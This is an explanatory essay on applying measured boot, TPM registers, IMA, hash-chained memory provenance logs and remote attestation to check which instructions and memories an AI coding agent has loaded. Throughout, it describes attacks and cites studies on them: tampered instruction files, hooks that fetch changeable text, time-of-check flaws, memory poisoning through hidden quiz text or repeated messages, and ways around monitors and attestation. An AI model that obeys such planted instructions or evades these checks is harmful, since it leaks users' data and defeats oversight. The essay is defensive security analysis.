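Like a file's hash, a register value can show that something changed, but not what. So the firmware also keeps an *event log*, which lists every item it measured along with its hash. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* describes an Ubuntu machine whose log had 136 entries that had gone into registers.

The log can be kept in ordinary memory, where an attacker could edit it, because the overseer can detect edits by checking the log against the register. The overseer starts from the register's initial value, calculates the result of extending it with each hash in the log, and compares that result with the real register. If they match, the log lists every measurement that the chip received, in the right order, and the overseer can look up each entry in a list of known-good values. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* describes using the registers to validate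 the details in the log.

A match still doesn't cover components that the system never measured. *TPMSpy* (2026) describes a tool that monitors the traffic between a virtual machine and its TPM. It can detect dropped, added, reordered or modified log entries, but an unmeasured component produces no event for it to observe.

Measured boot already covers some text as well as programs. The Linux start-up software systemd measures the contents of its boot loader's configuration file. It also measures the kernel command line, a string of start-up options, if the user or a configuration file has supplied one. Changing one word of the command line can alter how the whole system behaves, much as changing one line of `CLAUDE.md` can alter how an agent behaves.

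### Recording or refusing

Measured boot records what is loaded but doesn't stop it from running. The Trusted Computing Group's principle is that a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. In *secure boot*, by contrast, the firmware checks the boot loader's signature and refuses to start the loader if the signature is invalid. Secure boot acts immediately and needs no overseer, but it leaves no detailed record. It also accepts any version with a valid signature, including an old one with a known flaw, unless someone has revoked that version.

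An agent's harness could refuse to load an unapproved `CLAUDE.md`, which would block an attacker's edit but also a developer's typo fix. It could instead record the file's hash and load the file anyway. This would not interrupt the developer, but someone would have to read the record, and by then the agent may have leaked a password.

*Sealing* combines the two. The TPM encrypts a secret and decrypts it only when chosen registers hold chosen values. Osborn and Challener give the example of Microsoft's BitLocker, which seals the key to an encrypted disk, so the disk stays locked if malware has changed the boot loader. An organisation could seal an agent's passwords the same way. An altered agent would still start, but without the passwords. This helps only when the TPM releases the passwords, because it can't take them back once the agent has them.

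### Files opened after start-up

The boot chain ends around when the kernel takes over, long before anyone launches an agent. Linux can continue it with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files as programs open them. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA adds each hash to its own log and extends a register with it, typically number 10. The log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties the log to the boot that preceded it. IMA also has an *appraisal* mode, the counterpart of secure boot, which denies access to a file whose hash or signature is wrong.

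The standard rules would not cover an agent's instructions. *IMA Policy*, in the IMA documentation, lists what they measure: every program that runs, shared libraries, kernel modules, firmware, and files that the administrator account opens for reading. A coding agent usually runs under an ordinary user's account, so the log would include the harness program but not the `CLAUDE.md` it read. An administrator would have to add a rule for instruction files.

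The same documentation advises measuring only files that rarely change. Each new version adds a record of up to about 300 bytes, and the overseer can't judge a hash that is on no approved list. Instruction files appear stable enough. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public code collections and found that 58 percent had never changed since they were first saved. The median file had 0.4 saved versions a month. The files were typically only four months old, so the share that never changes will fall, but approving a new hash every few months is still manageable. Memory can change in every session and has no approved version, so it needs a record of where each entry came from instead.

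By default, IMA also doesn't record a file again if it has already recorded the same hash. If an attacker swaps in an altered `CLAUDE.md` and later restores the original, the log shows that programs read both versions, but not which one the latest session loaded.

### Measuring one agent session

For an agent, the kernel could start the chain by measuring the harness program before running it. The harness would then measure its settings and hooks, the system prompt, the instruction files and the tool descriptions, in a fixed order. It would put each into the context only after extending the register with its measurement.

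The example below uses three-digit numbers in place of real hashes. Extending the register means multiplying the old value by 37, adding the measurement and keeping the last three digits. In the altered session, someone has changed one line of the user's `CLAUDE.md`.

| Item, in order | Clean measurement | Clean register | Altered measurement | Altered register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | – | 000 |
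| Harness program | 482 | 482 | 482 | 482 |
| Settings and hooks | 917 | 751 | 917 | 751 |
| System prompt | 305 | 092 | 305 | 092 |
| User's `CLAUDE.md` | 664 | 068 | 239 | 643 |
| Project's `CLAUDE.md` | 530 | 046 | 530 | 321 |
| Tool descriptions | 128 | 830 | 128 | 005 |

The edit changes one measurement, from 664 to 239. Every register value from that point on differs, although the last two items are identical in both sessions. The overseer expects 830, finds 005, and goes through the log until it reaches the first hash that is not on the approved list. It then compares that file with its approved copy and finds the edit.

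The real function has to be a cryptographic hash because, with the simplified arithmetic, an attacker in the altered session could extend the register once more with 645 and get 830 again. With SHA-256, there is no practical way to calculate such a correction.

Measured boot is harder for an agent than for a computer because a computer starts once and then runs for days, while a user may open twenty agent sessions in that time. If all the sessions extend the same register, its value depends on every session since the last restart, so the overseer has to use the log. If each session gets a fresh register, something must be able to reset it, and an attacker with that power could load the altered text, reset the register, and send it the measurements of the clean text. The harness and the user's account must therefore be unable to reset the register.

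The list of measured items also has to be complete. If the chain covered only the agent's own files, it would end in the approved value even with the command-line alias from the Cisco attack in place.

### Where to take the measurement

The example assumes that the harness gives the model the same text it measured. An altered loader could hash the clean `CLAUDE.md`, extend the register correctly and send the model a different text. The harness program's own hash should reveal the alteration, because the kernel hashes the program before it runs. But IMA measures a file when a program first accesses it and does not detect later changes to the program in memory, so an attacker could modify the running harness without changing the recorded hash.

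Hooks are a simpler way to get around measured boot. A hook can be a three-line script that downloads a text and prints it. An overseer might approve the script because the text at that address is a harmless style guide. If the attacker later changes the text, the script's hash stays the same.

The measurement therefore has to cover the bytes that go to the model. The relay described earlier can take this measurement, since it reads each request on its way to the provider. The loader edits the text before sending it, so the relay can't check it against the hash of the file on disk. Instead, the overseer would run a clean harness on the approved files and record the hash of each part of the resulting request. In later sessions, the relay would check the system prompt, instruction files and tool descriptions against those hashes, and match parts such as the working folder against a pattern.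 Any text that matched neither a hash nor a pattern would need an explanation. The overseer would have to record new hashes after each harness update, because the update may change the system prompt.

The relay and its list must be kept where neither the agent nor any other program running under the same account can write to them. Another machine is the obvious place. The relay is then a root of trust and has the same weakness as the first firmware, because an attacker who controls it can make it approve anything.

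### Between the check and the use

A file can change after it is checked but before it is loaded. Suppose a program hashes `CLAUDE.md` and finds the approved value, and the loader opens the file a tenth of a second later. If a script replaces the file in between, the new text enters the agent's context, but the record still shows the approved hash. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw.

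The remedy for a single file is to read it once, hash the bytes in memory and pass on those same bytes. IMA can't always do this because the program reads the file itself, but it records a violation if one program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, or the reverse. Some file systems run as ordinary programs and can return different contents when a file is opened and when it is read, so IMA's documentation calls them inherently untrusted.

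Agents have the same flaw when they check a file or web page and then act on it after it has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built the first set of tests for this flaw, with 66 user tasks. They combined three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked item had changed, and merging tools so that the check and the use happen together. This reduced the share of task runs with a vulnerability only from 12 to 8 percent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found just two papers on the flaw, the second of which showed it in ten open-source browser agents.

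Even a perfect measurement at launch covers only what has loaded by then. In the Claude Code session described earlier, the context doubled between the user's first request and the agent's explanation of the bug, so half of the context at that point was not there to measure at the start. Some instruction files also load or reload during a session.

The harness or relay could measure each new piece of text as it arrives. This works as well for an instruction file that loads late as for one loaded at launch, because the overseer can compare the file's hash with that of its approved version. A web page or the output of a test has no approved version, so the overseer has nothing to compare its hash with. The hash can still help an investigator confirm what the model received, if someone has also kept the text.

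Measured boot has a similar gap because it records the programs a computer loads but not the documents they later open. This is usually tolerable on an ordinary computer because a word processor doesn't follow instructions written in a document. But a model may treat any sentence in its context as an instruction, so unmeasured content can matter as much as what was measured.

### Two designs for agents

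Madatha's design, Rel(AI)Build, checks instructions at installation. An organisation keeps a registry of approved agent definitions with their SHA-256 hashes. The installer hashes each definition it fetches and stops if the hash doesn't match the registry's. It then writes a *lockfile*, a list of what it installed and from where, and attaches an HMAC, a hash of the list that also depends on a secret key.

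Madatha tested this on a registry of 237 definitions. In ten cases someone had altered an item after the registry recorded its hash, and the installer stopped all ten. Madatha cautions that the tests confirm only "that a hash check detects a changed hash" and do not show how effective the check is in the field.

The check protects the path from the registry to the user's machine. After that, the protection is thin:

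- **The key is within reach.** By default, any program running under the user's account can read the key and forge the stamp. The installation script in the Cisco attack ran with exactly those rights. An organisation could use a signing key kept elsewhere, but the current version doesn't support one.
- **The stamp covers the original definition.** The installer translates each definition into the format of the user's tool, such as Claude Code or Cursor. The stamp refers to the hash of the original and not to the translated file, which is the one the harness loads.
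- **The audit log is weaker than a TPM register.** Madatha calls it hash-chained, but the published checking procedure hashes each line separately. An attacker who rewrites a line can also recompute its hash, and deleting a whole line leaves the others valid.

Rel(AI)Build also checks for later edits by comparing the set of words in a definition with the set in the last version a person reviewed. It divides the number of words the two sets share by the number that appear in either, and treats a score of 0.80 or more as low risk. A hash comparison would detect even a single changed letter, but this check can rate a malicious edit as low risk. If the reviewed version has 100 distinct words, an attacker can add 25 new ones and still score 0.80, and 25 words are enough to tell the agent to leak a key without mentioning it.

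*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) places the check just before the system calls the model. A monitor compares the identity of the running model, the code behind a particular tool, and the SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with approved values, and blocks the call if any of them doesn't match.

The test was a simulation with five models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

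| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden order added to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A different model substituted | 0% | 100% |
| A tool replaced with a malicious version | 81% | 100% |
| An instruction hidden in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Without the check, an attack failed only if the model happened to refuse. No model could refuse the substitution, because the substitute simply did the job. The attack in the last row again uses the unmeasured part of the context, since the hidden instruction arrives in a student's records after the prompt has passed the check.

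The 100 percent figures show that the comparison works when the monitor hasn't been compromised and has the right bytes. The monitor runs in the same process as the agent and relies on what the host machine reports, without a TPM. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that it guarantees nothing against an attacker who controls the host. The tool check identifies a tool by its function and module names, so a malicious edit that kept both names would presumably pass. The check also runs only once, when a request enters the system, so agents that the request reaches later go unchecked.

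The prompt hash covers only the system prompt, which made up about half of the text loaded before the user's request in the Claude Code session. The rest, including both `CLAUDE.md` files and the memory index, would need its own hashes.

The table sets the two designs beside the stronger arrangements that no one has yet tested on an agent in these studies.

| Point of measurement | Levels of compromise it can expose | Root of trust |
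|---|---|---|
| At installation (Madatha) | Level 1, if the change came before installation | The registry, the installer and the user's account |
| In the agent's process, before the model call (Nguyen and Husain) | Level 1 for the system prompt, and level 2 if the loader changes that prompt but not the monitor | The monitor's process and the machine |
| In the kernel, after a measured boot | Level 1 and level 2 for the files it covers, and level 3 for altered boot software | The first firmware, the TPM, and a kernel that stays intact while running |
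| At a relay on another machine | Levels 1 and 2, and level 3 if the altered machine sends altered text | The relay and its list of approved hashes |

None of them exposes level 4, because text added inside the hosted service enters the context after all the customer-side measurements are done. Only a measurement inside the provider's service could cover that text, and the customer would need a way to verify that measurement remotely.

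## Memory that is meant to change: recording where each entry came from

When an agent updates its memory every day, there is no approved version to compare hashes with. The hash of `MEMORY.md` changes both when the agent notes a new test command and when it saves an instruction planted on a web page. To approve each new version, someone would have to read every note the agent takes.

The overseer can instead check *provenance*, a record of who or what wrote a piece of text, when, and from which source. They may not know what a memory file should contain today, but they can still find out that an entry came from a stranger's web page.

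### A log that only grows

An *append-only log* accepts new entries at the end and never changes old ones. For an agent's memory, each entry would hold the text, its writer, its source, the earlier entries it draws on (its *parents*) and a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n−1 ‖ contents of entry n)

A TPM extends a register with this calculation. The example below uses the earlier three-digit arithmetic (multiply by 37, add, keep the last three digits), with a number standing for each entry's contents.

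| Entry | Text | Writer | Source | Parents | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deploy only on weekdays | User | User's message | – | 214 | 214 |
| 2 | Upload the logs of failed tests to a certain help site | Agent | Web page | – | 586 | 504 |
| 3 | Run the tests with `make test` | Agent | Project file | – | 341 | 989 |
| 4 | Run `make test`, then upload the logs of any failure to the help site | Agent | Memory | 2, 3 | 709 | 302 |
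| 5 | Before a release, run the tests, upload failure logs and deploy on a weekday | Agent | Memory | 1, 4 | 158 | 332 |

Suppose an attacker edits entry 2 so that its source reads "User's message", which changes its contents from 586 to 623. Its hash becomes 541, and the last hash in the log changes from 332 to 493. An overseer who noted 332 will see that someone has rewritten the log. But an attacker who can write to the log can also recompute every hash, so the overseer has to keep the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. The overseer can also use that copy to detect whether an attacker has deleted the last few entries.

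Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a memory system like this in *MemLineage*. Each writer signs its entries with its own key, and the log is a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash covers all of them. This lets someone prove that an entry is in the log without sharing the rest. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one took less than 0.1, both negligible compared with a model call.

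### Tracing an entry and rolling back

Suppose the agent now tries to upload a log containing customer data, and the overseer finds entry 5 in its context. Entry 5 lists entries 1 and 4 as parents, entry 4 lists 2 and 3, and entry 2 came from a web page. The overseer then looks for every entry that draws on entry 2, directly or through other entries. Entry 4 draws on entry 2, and entry 5 draws on entry 4, so the overseer must remove all three but can keep entries 1 and 3.

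Deleting only entry 2 would have left two versions of the instruction in memory. Restoring a backup from before entry 2 would have removed all three, but also the harmless note about `make test`. The overseer can also search the source column for anything else the agent saved from the same site.

The overseer can delete an entry without rewriting the log by adding a *tombstone*, a new entry that identifies the old one and gives the reason for removing it. The loader then skips the old entry, which stays in the log as evidence. In the example, entries 6, 7 and 8 would be tombstones for 2, 4 and 5. A clean session could then write a new release checklist from entries 1 and 3. As with a backup, the overseer has to stop any running sessions first.

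Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage records both parents and tombstones, but it uses the parents to block dangerous actions rather than to organise a rollback. The procedure works only for files that the log covers, so a log of `MEMORY.md` alone would have missed the rule that GPT-5.2 copied into `AGENTS.md` in the *Bad Memory* study.

### Who fills in the source

If the model itself records the source of each entry, an attacker can try to mislead it about the source too. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid instructions in ordinary quiz questions, which a user then asked Claude Code or OpenClaw to answer. The hidden text asked the agent to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain address to every new calendar event. Claude Code stored the rule in 83.0 percent of trials when the text was worded like the user's own request ("please help me..."), 54.4 percent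 when it was in the second person, and 48.1 percent when it was impersonal. OpenClaw stored the rule about equally often in all three styles. A model that mistakes such text for the user's request will probably record the user as the source.

The harness's record is more reliable because the harness tracks which tool returned which text. But it can't distinguish what a user pasted from what they typed, so a harness that records sources by channel will list the user as the source of a pasted web page. In the same study, Claude Code stored the rule from 91.4 percent of plain-text sources and 61.9 percent of PDFs, and OpenClaw stored it from 99.4 and 67.2 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because plain text goes straight into the task, whereas a PDF arrives through a tool call and is more likely to be marked as untrusted. A harness altered at level 2 can also record a false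 source for any entry.

### What a summary does to the record

An entry's source is most easily lost when an agent condenses old material to save space. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe six kinds of memory attack on OpenClaw and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, including one that targets this step. They repeated a malicious message, sometimes in different words, across the material the agent read. When the model condensed the session, it tended to treat repeated content as important. The message reached memory in 45.1 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2 percent on Hermes. Prompts for condensing a session typically include no instruction to keep trusted and untrusted text apart, so one sentence of the summary can combine the user's wishes with a stranger's.

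A signature doesn't help with this. The agent really did write the summary, so its signature is valid, and it shows nothing about what the agent had read. Ouyang and Hou tested the difference with three attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry from a writer the system doesn't recognise | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Outside text that the agent saved under its own signature | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |
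| An instruction that emerged when the agent summarised outside text | Succeeded | Succeeded | Blocked |

These tests were scripted and used no live model, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would work in practice. In a small test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

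Everything depends on the list of parents being right. The simplest rule counts every retrieved entry and tool result in the context as a parent of whatever the agent writes next. That misses little, but if the agent reads one web page in the morning and the session runs all day, every later note descends from that page. To narrow the list, MemLineage can ask a second model to score from 0 to 1 how much each parent influenced the new entry. Every entry also has a distrust level, from 0 for the user's own text to 3 for outside text. A new entry takes the highest level among the parents whose score exceeds a threshold τ:

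distrust(c) = the maximum of distrust(p), over all parents p of c with score(p, c) > τ

The scores can fall with each successive summary. If the first summary of a web page scores 0.9 and each later one scores 30 percent less than the one before, the scores are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary has no parent above the threshold, so the system trusts it by default. An attacker can get the same result sooner if the outside text is missing from the list or if trusted material dilutes its influence. In one test, a score of 0.20 was low enough for the attack to succeed.

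Stricter settings closed all of these gaps, but the setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly. An overseer should keep the weak parents in the log, even if they are too uncertain to justify blocking an action, because the overseer needs them to search for descendants of a bad page.

### Valid signatures on bad text

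Two other designs sign the text that passes between steps of a task. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), each prompt that an agent derives from an earlier one carries the signature of its parent, the user's original request and a policy. The policy can only become stricter. A new prompt may use a resource only if its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow it, and a ban on any prompt also applies to every prompt derived from that one. If the user asks for an analysis of sales data and the policy forbids access to passwords, no later prompt can restore that access, even if the model generates a convincing reason for it.

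The agent's working record has its own hash chain. Each new hash covers the previous hash, the signature on the tool request and the tool's result. A fabricated line such as "User has admin role" would break the chain, because no signed request produced it. But a poisoned web page fetched by an authorised tool is a valid result, so it enters the chain normally. After that, only the policy limits what the page can do.

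Rajagopalan and Rao report that the design detected 100 percent of representative attacks in six categories, with no false alarms. The paper omits the full details of the evaluation, so this figure is weak evidence. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that the design does not verify intent and cannot tell whether a policy is complete or correct.

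In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what signing contributes. In their tests, one agent read a user's request and passed the requirements to other agents, and a final agent made a decision, such as which access rights to grant. Each requirement is like a memory entry, since one model writes it and another acts on it later. The first agent had to copy each requirement word for word from the request and add a rule that code could check. The harness dropped any quotation that did not appear in the request, signed the list of remaining requirements, and checked the final decision against it.

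The table shows how often Qwen3-8B committed to a decision that broke a requirement, with 48 tasks in each cell.

| Attack | Unchecked list | Checked list, unsigned | Checked list, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Someone alters a requirement on the way | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| A tool's result announces a false revision | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A tool's result tells the final agent that a requirement is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

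Across the three attacks combined, signed lists cut unsafe decisions from 69.4 to 9.0 percent. But the signature helped only against the attack that altered the list in transit, and in 97.9 percent of those runs the system stayed safe by refusing to act. Unsigned lists did equally well against the other two attacks, because the improvement came from checking the decision with code.

Chen and colleagues also gave a language model the same information and asked it to do the checking. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7 percent and the model caught 59.0 percent. The code also raised fewer false alarms. This is a good argument for using code to check requirements that can be written as formulas, as all of those in the study could. Many memory entries, such as "the user prefers cautious changes", can't be written that way.

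The signature did not help when the attack came before signing. Adding one line to the material that the first agent read raised the rate of unsafe decisions from 14.6 to 37.5 percent for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1 to 63.9 percent for gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7 to 97.2 percent for gemma-4-12b. All of those decisions relied on a list that was already corrupt when the harness signed it. An agent that saves a misleading web page to memory and signs the entry has the same problem.

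A strict set of checks before signing blocked all the unsafe decisions in this test, but it also refused 45.8, 11.1 and 22.2 percent of harmless requests for the three models. These results are a best case, because the checks' word lists came from the fixed wording of the test's own attacks.

### Filters before storage, reminders after it

An overseer could try to stop malicious text before it reaches memory. Many products already scan what an agent reads for *prompt injection*, meaning commands hidden in outside text. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences on a benchmark with 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless cases. They separated attacks with an obvious signal, such as "Remember for future sessions", from attacks that read like ordinary information. One of the latter was a network guide stating that users should re-enter their password at a certain address to stay connected.

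| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms | Obvious attacks caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its filter, did best but still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Adapting it to memory attacks lowered its detection rate to 61.6 percent. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection rate only to 47.7 percent and produced more false alarms. The filters probably struggle because these attacks contain no command to find. Whether the password address is genuine depends on who runs the network, which the text doesn't include.

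Huang and colleagues tried a simpler defence. Before and after the user's prompt, they reminded the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule. The table shows the percentages for the calendar rule without and with the reminder, averaged over three models.

| Outcome | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
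| Agent stored the rule from an image | 65.6 → 2.2 | 50.0 → 0.0 |
| Agent stored the rule from a PDF | 83.3 → 6.7 | 53.3 → 0.0 |
| Agent stored the rule from plain text | 96.7 → 84.4 | 100.0 → 66.7 |
| Agent obeyed a stored rule in a later session | 96.7 → 96.7 | 97.8 → 96.7 |

The reminder worked well while the rule was still visibly part of someone else's document, but it made almost no difference once the rule was in memory, perhaps because the rule then looked like the user's own preference. Leong found something similar in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*. As one defence, Leong instructed nine open-weight models to check where recalled facts came from and to refuse stored orders to send data out. The attack still succeeded in 77.8 percent of runs, and the models had no record to check the facts against.

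Waiting doesn't reliably help either. After five harmless sessions, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash still followed the calendar rule in 93.3 percent of trials, though the rate for some other rules fell considerably.

### Watching what the agent retrieves

Provenance can also be used to detect when a stored instruction leads to an action. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied a detector that sees only the names and order of an agent's tool calls and flags cases where the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends something out. When an attacker's address was available only through a logged memory tool, any successful attack had to produce this pattern, and all 289 did.

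A useful assistant also produces this pattern when it looks up a colleague's preferences and writes an email. Depending on the model, between 24.7 and 57.6 percent of harmless runs triggered the alarm. If 100 of 10,000 sessions involved an attack, the detector would raise about 2,445 false alarms even at the lower rate, and Leong calculates that at most 3.85 percent of all alarms would be real. Checking the recipient as well doesn't solve this. A rule against unapproved recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses, and combining the two checks still flagged 45 percent. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

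The detector also detects no retrieval when the harness loads memory automatically, as Claude Code does with `MEMORY.md` at the start of a session. This gap is easier to close because a harness can log each load as a separate event.

These results count against one narrow kind of provenance, the fact that an agent consulted its memory before acting. The detector wasn't given any record of where the memory came from, so the results don't count against recording that. An alarm that fired only when a retrieved entry was derived from outside text should be rarer, though agents that work with email and web pages all day would still set it off often.

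### What stricter rules cost

Saving less is the surest way to keep bad text out of memory. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and Hermes with the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model runs a search. Attacks reached memory in 66.7 percent of cases on Hermes and 34.3 percent on OpenClaw. For each kind of attack, the storage rate can be multiplied by the share of stored entries that later affected the agent. The average of these products is about 43 percent for Hermes and 5 percent for OpenClaw. But the benchmark doesn't measure how much useful information each agent retained, so it doesn't show how much OpenClaw's users lose because it saves less.

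Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested stricter memory rules for email assistants. Their attack got into the agent's memory about 98 percent of the time and later influenced the agent about 60 percent of the time. The defence has three levels of strictness for saving entries and an optional screen that reviews entries when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues conclude that it dramatically reduces the attack's success with little loss of usefulness. One of their examples shows why some loss is hard to avoid. The attacker's email announces that a colleague has a new address, and a genuine announcement would look the same. An agent that refuses to learn addresses from email is safe from this attack but will keep writing to people's old addresses.

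A blunter restriction is to remove the tool that reads stored values. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, this stopped the attack completely for eight of nine models, but an agent that can't read its memory gets little benefit from it. Some models served through Amazon's Bedrock also bypassed the restriction by finding the attacker's instruction again in the document store, and the attack succeeded in 32.5 to 97.5 percent of their runs.

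MemLineage tries to avoid this choice by letting the agent save and recall outside text but not base a sensitive action on it. In the example, the agent could still tell the user what the web page recommended, but it could not upload the logs. The check can apply to each detail of an action separately, so the recipient of a payment must come from a trusted bill even if an untrusted note is in the context. Across 13 legitimate actions with mixed sources, this approach completed 9 and kept out every value the attacker supplied. Blocking every sensitive action whenever untrusted text was in the context completed none.

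That doesn't prevent harm that involves no sensitive action. If the bad advice about API keys in the Cisco demonstration had come from a web page, the agent could have repeated it to the user without calling any tool, so there would have been nothing to block. The harness could still use the log to show the user where the advice came from.

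## Remote attestation: proving to someone else what was loaded

A TPM's register and the latest hash of a memory log are stored on the machine that runs the agent. An overseer elsewhere has to request them from that machine, and an attacker who controls it can send back a clean machine's values. *Remote attestation* lets the overseer detect false values. The machine returns an *attestation*, a statement of its measurements signed with a key that its ordinary software can't read.

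The usual terms come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published this document in 2023 for information, so it defines roles and messages but no protocol that products must follow. There are three main roles:

- The *attester* is the machine whose state is in question. It produces the evidence.
- The *verifier* compares the evidence with known-good values and issues a result.
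- The *relying party* acts on the result, for example by letting the machine onto a network.

An overseer can be both verifier and relying party. Someone also has to supply the known-good values. The maker of a harness could publish the hash of the harness program, but only the organisation using the agent knows which version of its `CLAUDE.md` it approved.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a company's password server gives passwords to an agent only if the agent has loaded approved text. In the earlier three-digit example, the register held 830 after the clean session and 005 after the altered one.

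| Step | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The verifier sends a new random number, called a *nonce* | 7316 | The machine can't reuse an answer from a time when it was clean |
| 2. The TPM reads its own register | 830 if clean, 005 if altered | Altered software can't supply a value of its choice |
| 3. The TPM signs the register value and the nonce together, with a key that stays in the chip | A signature over 830 and 7316 | Nobody can invent a statement or edit one on its way |
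| 4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate | The key belongs to a real TPM | A program that imitates a TPM can't pass |
| 5. The verifier compares the nonce and the register value with those it expects | 7316 matches and 830 is on the list | A truthful report of altered text can't pass |
| 6. The relying party acts on the result | The server releases the passwords | An altered agent doesn't get them |

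An attacker can still try to get around the exchange with a second machine. The altered machine forwards the nonce to a clean one, which correctly signs 830 and 7316, and the altered machine passes the answer on. Every check in the table succeeds. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that evidence be tied to the machine it describes. A company can do this by accepting only the keys of its own machines and recording which key belongs to which machine.

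The nonce also shows only that the signature is new, not that the measurement is. If the harness measured its files at nine o'clock and the overseer sends a nonce at ten, the register may still describe the files as they were at nine. The state can also change just after the TPM signs. Birkholz and colleagues accept that this gap always exists and that a verifier can only limit how old an answer may be.

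Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the exchange with a record of an agent's action attached. The signed statement covered the machine's registers, a nonce and a hash of that record. The verifier accepted the untampered case and rejected a changed measurement of the model, an old answer to a new nonce, and a forged action record presented with a genuine signature. The test used a software-emulated TPM and a placeholder value for the model's measurement, so it supports the protocol's logic but not the security of any hardware.

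### Trusted execution environments

A TPM's record of an agent session is reliable only if the operating system measures the harness and stays uncompromised afterwards. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) reduces this dependence on the operating system. It is a hardware-isolated area that runs code its host cannot alter, and it can sign statements about that code. It can hold a single program or, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory so the host's operating system can't read it.

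When code loads into a TEE, the hardware hashes it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists what the remote party checks: the signature, the hash and the nonce, as with a TPM.

For an agent, this would help most at level 3. A compromised host could still shut the agent down, but it could not rewrite the agent's context in memory. But the host usually supplies files and carries network traffic, so text from outside the TEE needs a separate check.

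### Proof-of-Guardrail

A *guardrail* is a program that screens what goes into and comes out of an agent. Someone who chats with another person's agent, such as a bot on the messaging service Telegram, normally has to take the developer's word that it has one. The developer may have good reason not to show the agent's code and prompts, since they are trade secrets. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE to prove that the guardrail ran while keeping the agent private:

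1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public *wrapper*, a program through which all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass, along with any tool calls.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and guardrail and records their hash, m.
3. The developer then loads the private agent and its prompts, which the TEE does not measure.
4. A user sends a message x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a reply r.
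5. The wrapper computes d = H(x, r) and asks the TEE for a signed document that contains m and d.
6. The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the public code, and recomputes d from the message and reply.

The value m shows which guardrail ran, and d ties the proof to one conversation, so the developer can't attach it to a different reply. Users can do the last step offline in about 5 milliseconds.

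The researchers built this in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, for OpenClaw agents that used GPT-5.1. They tried Llama Guard 3, a guardrail that flags unsafe content, and Loki, one that checks factual claims by searching the web. They also simulated three kinds of tampering. The check failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with a changed line of guardrail code, all 100 with a changed byte in the signed document, and all 100 with a changed reply. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the result mainly confirms that the software had no obvious bug.

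Running inside the TEE made each task 25 to 38 percent slower:

| Task | In the TEE | Outside | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's screening | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply, same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki's fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply, same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Signing added another tenth of a second. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as the small server OpenClaw could otherwise run on, mostly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in memory.

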